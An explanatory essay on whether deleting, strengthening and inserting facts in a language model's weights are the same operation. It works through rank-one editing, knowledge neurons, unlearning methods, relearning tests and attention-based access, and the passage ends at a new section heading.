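# Are deleting, strengthening and inserting knowledge in a language model the same operation?

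## How language models hold facts, and what the three operations do

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions resemble real text. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, one long run over a very large collection of documents, and the model acquires factual knowledge as a by-product. After pretraining, a model given the words "Paris is the capital of" puts most of its probability on "France", although nobody entered that fact by hand and no single weight encodes it.

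Developers often want to change a language model's knowledge after pretraining. They may want to delete a fact, such as a private person's address or a step in making a toxin, strengthen a fact that the model holds but often gets wrong, or insert a fact that was not in its training data. Researchers mostly use different tools to study deleting, strengthening and inserting, and they disagree about whether the three are one operation with different targets or different processes inside the network.

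### Facts inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which many papers call a feed-forward network. Both parts add their output to the vector at each position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step like this:

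h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the MLP adds. The running total is called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel through which the parts communicate. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

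Attention moves information between positions. In "Paris is the capital of", it can copy information from the position of "Paris" to the position of "of", where the model predicts the next word. The MLP processes each position separately and can add information that was not in the text.

That makes the MLP the natural place to look for stored facts, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read it as a memory. The layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them:

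FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a key, and multiplying the incoming vector x by a key measures how well the two match. The layer turns each match into a coefficient, uses it to scale the corresponding row of V (the value), and outputs the sum of the scaled values. Each key therefore detects a pattern, and its value is what the layer adds when that pattern appears. For example, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favours the word "while". In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to facts and looked for the individual neurons that express each one.

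Meng and colleagues use a coarser version that suits facts better. Their key is the whole pattern of activity inside the MLP at the last token of the subject's name, and their value is the vector that the second matrix returns for that pattern. When the key is the pattern for "Paris", the value carries properties of Paris, among them that it is the capital of France. (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own. They are unrelated, and the shared names are bad luck.)

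The memory picture is useful but incomplete. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe recall in three steps. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation ("capital of") moves to the final position. Attention in the upper layers then picks out the attribute that fits the relation, and some of the attention heads that do this store subject-attribute pairs in their own weights. A fact may therefore be stored in more than one place. Many recent models also use MLPs with an extra gating matrix, so the two-matrix formula is a simplification for them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the memory reading as one interpretation of the layer.

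### Deleting, strengthening and inserting as changes in a probability

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The relevant quantity is p(object | subject, relation), the probability that the model names the object when a prompt supplies the subject and the relation. Here, that is p(France | Paris, capital of). The triple has a direction, so the prompt "The capital of France is" tests a different probability.

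*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines the operations in a way that lets us compare them. Suppose a model gives "France" a probability of 0.7.

Deleting changes the weights to make p(France | Paris, capital of) as small as possible. Strengthening changes them to make the same probability as large as possible. The probability can usually be raised, because a model can rank the right object first and still give it a probability well below 1. Inserting, as Hase and colleagues study it, raises the probability of a different object, for example p(Italy | Paris, capital of).

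The change each operation makes should carry over to paraphrases such as "Paris serves as the capital city of". It should also leave other knowledge alone, so that Rome remains the capital of Italy. This second condition is called locality.

Strengthening and inserting are defined by which object should end up with the probability, but deleting is defined only by which object should lose it. The 0.7 then has to move to other countries, to "I don't know", or to gibberish, so two deletions can both succeed by this measure and leave very different models.

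The Italy example is also a special kind of inserting called overwriting, which means inserting a fact that contradicts one the model already holds. Overwriting lowers the probability of the old answer as it raises that of the new one. Probabilities sum to 1, so a model that gives Italy 0.95 has at most 0.05 left for France. By contrast, the model has no stored fact about who owns a bakery that opened in Paris last week, so it can only spread its probability over plausible names. Inserting the owner's name displaces those guesses rather than a stored fact.

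Overwriting a fact the model already holds is easy to confuse with adding a new one, because much of the research on "inserting" knowledge studies overwriting. Each item in CounterFact, a widely used test set built by Meng and colleagues, pairs a true fact with a false alternative for the edit to install. To study adding new facts, researchers have to invent them. For *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) generated random names and gave each a random year of birth. A finding about one kind of inserting may not hold for the other.

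### The main families of methods

Four families of methods do most of the work, and each has a usual job.

- Gradient-based unlearning, for deleting, runs training in reverse: it lowers the probability of the text to forget, usually while a second term holds performance on other text steady. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey its many variants.
- Knowledge editing, mostly for overwriting, calculates a change to a few chosen weights so that the key for a subject returns a new value. The best-known method is ROME, from Meng and colleagues.
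- Synthetic document finetuning, for inserting, continues ordinary training on many generated documents that take the new fact for granted.
- Reinforcement learning on factual answers, for strengthening, has the model answer a question several times, grades each answer right or wrong, and shifts probability towards the right ones. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, train models this way, with no written reasoning before the answer.

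Using different training methods for different operations makes the operations hard to compare. If gradient-based unlearning behaves differently from reinforcement learning, the cause could be the difference between deleting and strengthening or the difference between the two training methods. Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the same editing methods to every operation, which makes their design more informative than most for comparing them.

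### Content and access

A language model can answer a factual question wrongly because the fact is missing from its weights, or because the fact is there but the model fails to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares the first case to an empty library shelf and the second to a lost key. Content is the information about a fact that is present in the weights, whether or not the model can produce it. Access is how readily the model produces a fact whose content is there. In the paper's example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and a model may answer correctly when the question starts from Oasis but fail when it starts from the club.

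Calderon and colleagues test this distinction without inspecting the model's weights. They ask the model each question eight times and calculate the share of gradable answers that are correct. To test content, they give the model the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut off just before the answer, and have it either finish the sentence or answer a question. A majority of correct answers on either version counts as evidence that the model encodes the fact. To test access, they ask four questions without the passage, two wordings in each direction. The model must reach a majority on all four, because good access has to survive rewording.

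Yang and colleagues measure how well a model can access a fact by sampling 128 answers to a question and counting the correct ones. They explicitly do not treat the count as proof that the model stores the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) looks at the model's internal states instead, and defines hidden knowledge as present when some function of those states ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of the outputs.

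If a model passes any of these tests and could not have guessed the answer, that is good evidence that it holds the content. Failure is weak evidence that the content is absent, and weakest after a deletion, because the deletion may have trained the model to fail on exactly the kind of prompt the test uses.

### Suppression and removal

Deleting can therefore mean either suppression, which changes the outputs but leaves the content in the weights, or removal, which takes the content out of the weights. Either can bring p(France | Paris, capital of) close to zero, so we cannot tell from that probability alone which one happened.

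Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or suppress it. Gradient ascent and related methods are meant to remove it. Training a model to reply "I don't know" or to give wrong answers is meant to suppress it, as is scrambling the internal vectors a topic produces. These categories describe intent, and a method may not achieve what its designers intended. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate level, where a method weakens the internal representation of the knowledge without eliminating it.

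Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that remove the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, producing a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. This standard is clear, and it is the right one for a person who wants their own documents out of a model, but it can fail badly for a fact. Retraining without one encyclopaedia article on Paris would meet it, yet the new model would still link Paris to France, because countless other documents state or imply the connection. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make the general point that a model is not a database from which an engineer can delete an entry. Developers can leave documents out of a training run, but they cannot remove from the weights a pattern that the model has learned across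 many documents.

Deeb and Roger's standard applies to the fact itself. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which the year was 1949, and imagine training a model and then deleting the fact in both worlds. If the final weights show no predictable difference between the worlds, the information is gone. Formally, with Y for the true answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the deletion procedure, removal is complete when

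I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess from the rest of what the model holds. Paris fails that condition. A model that still holds where the French president lives and where parliament sits can work out the capital for itself. Yoon and colleagues raise a related difficulty: it is unclear whether a model that should forget the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in that capital.

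### The relearning test

Nobody can check the formal condition directly on a large model, because that would require training it repeatedly with the answer changed. Deeb and Roger use a relearning test instead.

The experimenter starts with a set of independent facts that the model holds, such as the years of twentieth-century events, so that learning some gives no help in guessing the rest. The experimenter deletes all of them, splits the set at random, retrains the model on one part, and tests it on the other. If the model can again recall the facts left out of the retraining, they were in the weights all along and the deletion had only blocked access to them. The deletion may have taught the model a general tendency to avoid a whole class of answers, in which case undoing the tendency for some facts undoes it for the others.

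In Deeb and Roger's version, each part has 157 facts, and they retrain on four parts and test on another. They delete using plain text but retrain and test with multiple-choice questions, so that the score measures knowledge of the facts rather than memory of particular wording. The score is the accuracy on the held-back facts after deletion and retraining, divided by the accuracy the original model reaches after the same retraining. An older test counted the training steps needed to bring deleted facts back, but it retrained the model on those same facts, so it couldn't separate recovering them from learning them again.

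In the relearning test, high recovery is strong evidence of suppression, provided that the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger check this by confirming that a model that never saw any of the facts gains nothing on one part of them from training on the others. Low recovery could mean that the content is gone, or that the deletion hid each fact separately, so that retraining on some does not restore the rest.

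### What "the same operation" can mean

The claim that deleting, strengthening and inserting knowledge are the same operation can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

Calling the operations the same can mean that they share an objective. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) take this view of editing and unlearning in *KnowledgeSmith*, where both try to move some of the model's answers towards a target and keep the others unchanged. In their illustration, the editing target is "Paris is the capital of Germany", and the unlearning target leaves the country blank.

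Calling deletion, strengthening and insertion the same operation can mean that they make the same kind of change at the same place in the weights. Methods with the same objective do not necessarily do this. Gradient ascent and ROME could both lower the probability of "France", but gradient ascent can shift every weight in a model, while ROME alters one matrix in one layer.

"The same operation" can also mean that the operations' effects last equally well under further training and spread equally far to related facts. Models with identical outputs can still differ in both respects. A transformer adds up the contributions of its parts, so the probability of "France" can fall either because a contribution has disappeared or because a new one cancels it. Models changed in these two ways would give the same answers right after the deletion, but later training that weakened the cancelling contribution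 would bring "France" back only in the model that relied on it.

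## The view that all three are one operation with different targets

On the simplest view, deleting, strengthening and inserting a fact are the same operation, and only the target answers differ. The three share a goal, and in one important family of methods they also share the arithmetic that changes the weights.

### A shared objective

Luo and colleagues write editing and unlearning as a single optimisation problem with two sets of prompts. Positive probes, Q⁺, are prompts whose answers should change, such as "What is the capital of France?". Preservation probes, Q⁻, are prompts whose answers should stay the same, such as a question about the president of the United States. Starting from weights θ, the developer looks for new weights θ′ that minimise

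L_task(θ′; Q⁺) + λ_pres · L_pres(θ′; Q⁻) + λ_reg · R(θ′, θ)

L_task measures how far the model's answers on Q⁺ are from a target distribution, q_target, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. L_pres measures how far the answers on Q⁻ have drifted, and R measures how much the weights have changed. The two λs set how much L_pres and R count relative to L_task.

Editing and unlearning then differ only in q_target, which for unlearning favours no particular answer. Luo and colleagues do not discuss strengthening, but the same formula covers it. The developer strengthens the fact about Paris with a target probability of 0.99 on France, overwrites it with 0.99 on Italy, and deletes it with a target spread evenly over many countries.

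Deleting, strengthening and inserting knowledge do share an objective, which is to change some outputs and keep others fixed. But we can describe almost any change to a model this way, including teaching it to answer in rhyme, so the shared objective can't show that the three operations are alike inside the network. Methods whose effect on the weights we can write down exactly provide better evidence.

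### The rank-one edit

ROME, the editing method from Meng and colleagues, changes a single matrix W, the second matrix of the MLP in one middle layer. As in the memory picture, W turns a subject's key k into its value Wk. The keys of many facts form the columns of a matrix K, and their values form the columns of V. Meng and colleagues treat W as the matrix that minimizes the squared error between WK and V.

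An edit chooses one key k\* (say, for Paris) and a new value v\*. It then looks for the matrix Ŵ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible but returns exactly v\* for k\*:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² such that Ŵk\* = v\*

The solution takes a few lines. Write C for KKᵀ, which records how the keys vary together. Because W was already the best fit, WC = VKᵀ. With the constraint added, the condition for a minimum becomes ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to find (a Lagrange multiplier). Subtracting one equation from the other gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and so

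Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k\* and using the constraint gives Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change to W is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. Its numerator is the new value, v\*, minus the current value. Everything else in the formula depends on the key and on C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Deleting, strengthening and inserting therefore differ only in the choice of v\*.

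To find v\*, ROME searches for a vector that, when substituted for the MLP's output at the end of the subject's name, makes the model name the new object. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Paris is a" close to what they were. In a test of 10,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, this procedure raised the share of prompts with the required answer from 22.2% to 99.8%. To strengthen a fact, a developer can search for a vector that makes the true object more likely, and to delete it, one that makes the true object less likely. The update to W is then computed the same way in each case.

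The weight change is linear in v\*, so changes add up. Deleting the old value and then inserting a new one at the same key therefore gives exactly the same weights as overwriting in one step, which also supports the one-operation view.

ROME's successors keep this structure. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, set out two of them compactly. MEMIT writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In each layer it minimises

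‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and desired values of the edited facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold those of the knowledge to preserve. ROME's exact constraint has become a penalty, so new facts and old ones compete.

AlphaEdit removes most of this competition. It multiplies the weight change Δ by a projection P that keeps only the directions the old keys do not use. The old keys usually use every direction slightly, so AlphaEdit treats the least-used ones as free. Since PK₀ ≈ 0, the old keys return their old values however large Δ becomes. Eskandar and colleagues put the preparation time at about 56 hours on one A100 graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, though a developer has to do it only once per model. In both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the choice between deleting, strengthening and inserting again affects only the desired values.

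### A worked example of the side effects

The rank-one formula also predicts what an edit does to other subjects. For any other key k, the layer's output shifts by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. For example, suppose C is the identity matrix, so it drops out. Suppose also that Paris has the key (1, 0) and the current value (2, 0), and that a neighbouring subject, Lyon, has the key (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is then 0.6, so Lyon's output shifts by 0.6 times the change the edit makes to the value for Paris.

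| Operation on Paris | New value | New minus current | Shift in Lyon's output | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−1.2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Strengthening by half | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| Overwriting | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | (−1.2, 1.2) | about 1.7 |

The same formula gives three different side effects. Overwriting disturbs Lyon most because it must cancel the old value as well as write a new one. If the layer had stored nothing about Paris, so that the current value was (0, 0), inserting (0, 2) would have shifted Lyon by only 1.2.

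These differences do not count against the one-operation view, because the side effect depends on how far the edit moves the value, not on which operation it is. Strengthening the fact further, to (4, 0), would shift Lyon by 1.2, as much as deleting it does. If an experiment finds that overwriting has larger side effects than strengthening, a defender of the view can reply that the overwrite moved the value further. To refute the view, the experiment would have to find a difference between edits that move the value the same distance.

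The example makes deletion look easier than it is. In a real model, the value for Paris carries many properties besides its status as a capital, and setting that value to zero would remove all of them from that layer's output. A careful deletion needs a value that keeps the river and the museums but leaves out the capital, and the formula doesn't supply one. The formula also covers only one matrix at a time, while a model may store a fact in several places.

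### Knowledge neurons

In an older experiment, a few neurons seemed to act as a dial for each fact, which also suggested that the three operations are one. Dai and colleagues worked with BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in a sentence. To score a neuron, they gradually raised its activity from zero to its normal level and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact.

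Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31.17%. Neurons that Dai and colleagues picked for high activity alone made little difference: zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. The percentages are relative, so zeroing the first group would take a probability of 0.7 down to about 0.5, which is closer to weakening a fact than deleting it.

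Dai and colleagues also used the neurons to overwrite facts. They subtracted the old answer's vector from each neuron's value and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. To erase a whole relation, such as place of birth, they set the values of 20 neurons to zero. BERT's perplexity on that relation, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, roughly doubled, while its perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1%. The same small set of neurons could apparently weaken a fact, strengthen it or replace it.

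*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) reports a similar pattern in three larger models, Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The questions combined two facts that the models knew separately, as in "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" Amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 31% to 38% of the wrong answers, and zeroing them made 64% to 92% of the right answers wrong. Changing random neurons had much smaller effects in two of the models, but in Llama 2 amplifying random neurons still corrected 18% of the wrong answers, so part of the gain there did not depend on the particular facts.

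Later work has challenged the idea that these neurons store facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the method identifies neurons for grammar just as readily, including one in BERT that responds to plural words such as "these" and "those". Editing the grammar neurons shifted probabilities but changed at most 5.2% of BERT's predictions. They also cite an earlier evaluation in which editing neurons for facts produced the desired answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the test set.

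Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, and it changed the intended answer almost every time, but the change was narrow. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made the model send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. That may be too strong, since a model can store a fact in one direction only, but the results show that an edit can produce exactly the intended answer and leave most of what we would call the fact unchanged.

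The result that fits the dial picture least well comes from *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), which repeated the neuron search on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh set the 20 highest-scoring neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. On average, it rose by 8 percentage points across the 20 prompts. Many of the same neurons turned up for nearly every prompt. Balogh argues that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", so setting them to zero makes the model more likely to give the answer that attention has already supplied.

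Balogh looked only at the last layer of one small model, and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT work the same way. Dai and colleagues also switched off about four neurons per fact, not 20. Balogh suggests that ROME, too, changes how a model routes information rather than what it stores, but ROME edits a middle layer, which Balogh did not test. The result does show that a neuron can matter a great deal to a fact without storing it, and that turning such a neuron down can strengthen the fact.

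The neuron experiments therefore support the one-operation view less than they once seemed to. Niu and colleagues' criticisms apply equally to all three operations, so they do not show that deleting differs from inserting. Balogh's result, if it holds more widely, would rule out the idea that each fact has a single dial, but the rank-one formula does not depend on that idea.

### Deleting by editing towards an empty answer

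If only the target differs, an editing method should be able to delete a fact when given a suitable target. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Editing as Unlearning* by taking five editing methods and replacing the usual new fact with a refusal such as "I don't know". They compared the results with those of standard unlearning methods, both on facts the models had learned in pretraining and on facts from invented business contracts, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning.

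The table gives some of the results for Llama 2 7B. Each score, from 0 to 1, shows how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's reply. A good deletion scores low on the facts to forget and high on the facts to keep. Before any deletion, the model scored 0.82 on the pretrained facts and 1.0 on the fine-tuned ones. WISE is an editing method that stores its edits in a side memory. Gradient ascent is the basic form of gradient-based unlearning, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on text to keep.

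| Method | Pretrained: forget | Pretrained: keep | Fine-tuned: forget | Fine-tuned: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

On the pretrained facts, AlphaEdit beat every unlearning method, as the one-operation view predicts. It beat gradient difference even though that method had the advantage of using examples of the knowledge to keep. On the fine-tuned facts, AlphaEdit damaged most of the knowledge it should have kept, WISE barely removed any of the target knowledge, and gradient difference did better than both. Li and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently and that editing suits the pretrained kind. The two datasets also differ in subject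 and format, so this explanation is still a guess.

ROME and MEMIT destroyed the model when they had to delete 40 facts. Li and colleagues found a repair that works only for deletion, because deletions can all share the answer "I don't know" while different insertions need different answers. The researchers joined five questions into one prompt with one refusal, which cut 80 edits to 16, and ROME and MEMIT then performed about as well as AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit sometimes produced stray words instead of an answer. The researchers also found that refusals the model had written for each question held up better when they reworded the questions.

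Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, varied the target more systematically. They compared the single word "dummy", a plausible wrong answer, and an avoidant answer that acknowledges the question but reveals no information. They used TOFU, a widely used test in which a model first learns about 200 fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them, in this case a tenth. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a reference model on data that leaves out the ones to be forgotten. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the edited model with this reference model, and a value above 0.05 means the test finds no significant difference between them.

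ROME passed with the target "dummy", reaching a forget quality of 0.121, but the edited model's score for general usefulness fell to 0.153, against 0.614 for the reference model. With the wrong and avoidant targets, ROME left the model unable to answer many questions. WISE preserved usefulness but fell far short of passing with any target, partly because the version tested did not apply its edits when the model generated text.

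The IKE method, with wrong answers as the target, gave the best balance, scoring 0.249 for forgetting and 0.473 for usefulness. But IKE adds examples to the prompt and doesn't change the weights, so it cannot delete anything from the model itself. No method passed with an avoidant target. The four standard unlearning methods that Hossain and Kagal ran for comparison also failed, so the failures are not limited to editing.

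Both studies give the view limited support by showing that editing methods can be used for deletion. They also show that the choice of target matters. The same method applied to the same facts can make the model forget them or badly damage the model, depending on which empty answer the developer chooses. Both studies judge success by the model's outputs or by the probabilities it gives to right and wrong answers, so neither shows whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

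Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, argue that deletion needs more than a new target. Their method steers the key for a fact towards a neutral state, such as the signal that ends a text. It then adds a term that no insertion requires:

‖V_fᵀ(ŴK_f)‖²

K_f holds the keys of the facts to forget, and V_f holds their old values. The term is zero only when the new outputs are at right angles to the old values. This could matter in the worked example, where the old value for Paris was (2, 0). If a developer picks (1, 1) as the neutral value, the edit will hit that target exactly, but the first number of the layer's output will still be half of what it was.

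For small batches of facts, Lin and colleagues enforce this condition strictly by multiplying W by a matrix that removes the old values' directions from everything the layer outputs. In the two-number example, Lyon and every other subject would also lose the first number. Removing 50 directions from a real layer does far less damage because the layer has thousands, but the change still differs in kind from ROME's edit to a single key.

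Lin and colleagues tested a variant that treats the extra term as a penalty, using 1,000 facts and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It reduced the average probability of the old answer from 22.1% to zero. AlphaEdit, which has no such term, reduced it to 1.4%, so the target alone accounted for most of the drop on the original wording. The gap was wider on rephrased questions, at 5.1% for the variant against 10.2% for AlphaEdit, but the variant also did more harm to neighbouring facts. On a second dataset, the variant lowered the old answer's probability only from 33.8% to 25.3%. ROME changed almost nothing in these tests, although it had destroyed the model in Li and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that its results depend heavily on the set-up.

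### How hard training pushes

The unity weakens most clearly when the developer deletes by gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the old answer without naming a new one. The reason lies in how a model turns scores into probabilities. It gives every token a score z, called a logit, and converts the scores with the softmax function:

p = e^z / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all tokens. Taking the logarithm gives log p = z − log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), and the derivative of this with respect to the token's own logit is

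∂ log p / ∂z = 1 − p

Ordinary training strengthens a fact by raising log p, where p is the probability the model gives the answer. Training changes the weights through the logits, and the gradient of log p with respect to the answer's logit is 1 − p. This gradient falls from 0.99 at p = 0.01 to 0.1 at p = 0.9, so strengthening slows down as p rises. Inserting a fact follows the same curve but starts with p close to zero, where the gradient is almost 1.

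Gradient ascent lowers log p, so it pushes with the same force in the opposite direction. The push grows from 0.1 when p = 0.9 to 0.99 when p = 0.01, so deleting speeds up as it succeeds. It also has no natural end, because log p has a maximum of 0 but no minimum. Even when the old answer's probability is one in a million, the model still receives nearly the full push at every step, and each step can damage something else because facts share weights.

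The same calculation shows where the lost probability goes. The derivative of log p with respect to any other token's logit is minus that token's probability. Suppose the model gives France 0.7, Belgium 0.2 and Italy 0.05. The first step of gradient ascent then raises Belgium's logit four times as much as Italy's. The method therefore moves probability mostly to the model's next-best guesses, although nobody chose them as targets.

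Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, attribute the well-known failures of gradient ascent to this push, which never fades. On TOFU, when the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth training step and then got sharply worse. Models trained further eventually produced gibberish. Stopping early would help, but the best step at which to stop varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

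Their remedy multiplies each gradient-ascent step by a damping weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

Here p_ref is the probability the original model gave to the answer, and β is a positive number the developer sets. At the start, p equals p_ref, so w = 1 and the method behaves like gradient ascent. As p falls far below p_ref, w falls towards zero. The quantity the method minimises also has a lower limit, which gradient ascent lacks. The table compares the pushes for a fact with p_ref = 0.9 and β = 1. A minus sign means a push downwards.

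| Current p | Strengthening | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.36 |
| 0.01 | +0.99 | −0.99 | −0.02 |

A smaller β gives less damping, and as β approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization. Strengthening a single answer by ordinary training slows in the same logarithmic way without any added damping, because 1 − p shrinks as the logit grows.

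The brake helps in practice. When the task was to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, only versions of negative preference optimization passed the 0.05 threshold. At 10%, only the version that also trained on the facts to keep passed.

A defender of the one-operation view can reasonably reply that the runaway push comes from gradient ascent, not from deletion itself. Training the model to answer "I don't know" raises the probability of that answer, so the push fades as it does for any other inserted answer. But the developer must then choose a target answer, because the fact itself does not supply one, and the model can start giving that answer to other questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions outside the material they were trained to forget.

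## The view that deleting and strengthening change access while inserting adds content

The one-operation view describes edits by where the probability should go. A rival view distinguishes them by what the weights already hold. On this view, if a model stores a fact but doesn't reliably produce it, strengthening only has to open a route to it, meaning the computation that leads from a question to the stored fact and then to the answer. Attention performs much of this computation. Deleting a fact only has to close the route. Inserting a fact must add new content to the weights because there is no stored fact to reach.

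This view is about what the usual methods do, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, ROME can strengthen a fact by writing a larger value into an MLP. The main support for the claim about deleting comes from relearning tests, in which deleted facts often return. The evidence on strengthening and inserting is newer and more mixed.

### How attention can hide a stored fact

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, gave an early and exact version of the idea. They analysed a transformer with one layer and no MLP. One matrix, W_V, stores the facts, and attention decides how much each part of the question counts. For a question with subject s and relation r, the score of an answer a is

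z(a) = α · φ(a)ᵀW_Vφ(s) + (1 − α) · φ(a)ᵀW_Vφ(r)

where φ gives the vector for a token and α is the share of attention on the subject. When a is the right answer, the product φ(a)ᵀW_Vφ(s) is the fact's salience, which measures how strongly the subject alone points to the answer. The product with φ(r) measures how strongly the wording alone points there. The words "capital of", for instance, favour country names in general.

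Suppose Paris gives France a score of 8, Moroni gives the Comoros a score of 3, and the wording gives the United States a score of 2 but adds nothing for France or the Comoros. The table shows the final scores as attention moves away from the subject.

| Attention on the subject | France, asked about Paris | Comoros, asked about Moroni | United States, either question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
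| 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

With attention at 0.5, the model answers both questions correctly. At 0.3 it gets the Moroni question wrong, and at 0.1 it gets both wrong, although W_V is the same in every row. Raising attention again restores both answers. But no amount of attention will produce a fact that W_V lacks, such as the owner of the new Paris bakery.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild assumptions about W_V, their model answers every question correctly when it attends equally to the subject and the wording, but with some other setting of the attention it gets some wrong. The model gets a fact wrong once α drops below a constant divided by the fact's salience, so as α falls, it gets weakly stored facts wrong first.

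They also prove that ordinary fine-tuning can cause the imbalance. When a training question concerns a poorly stored fact, the subject gives the model little help but the wording supports a plausible guess, so training shifts attention towards the wording. Training on well-stored facts shifts it back towards the subject. The prediction held for two real models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning on the better-known half of the facts beat fine-tuning on the lesser-known half by 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 6% on PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects. All the training answers were true, so accurate training data alone does not guarantee better access.

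The example also raises a problem for the view. When attention is at 0.3, a developer can restore the correct answer for the Comoros by raising either the attention or Moroni's score, from 3 to 5. Raising the score adds to what W_V stores, even though the model already held the fact. Facts can be stored more or less strongly, and from outside the model, a weakly stored fact can look the same as a strongly stored one that the model accesses poorly.

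### How much models store but fail to recall

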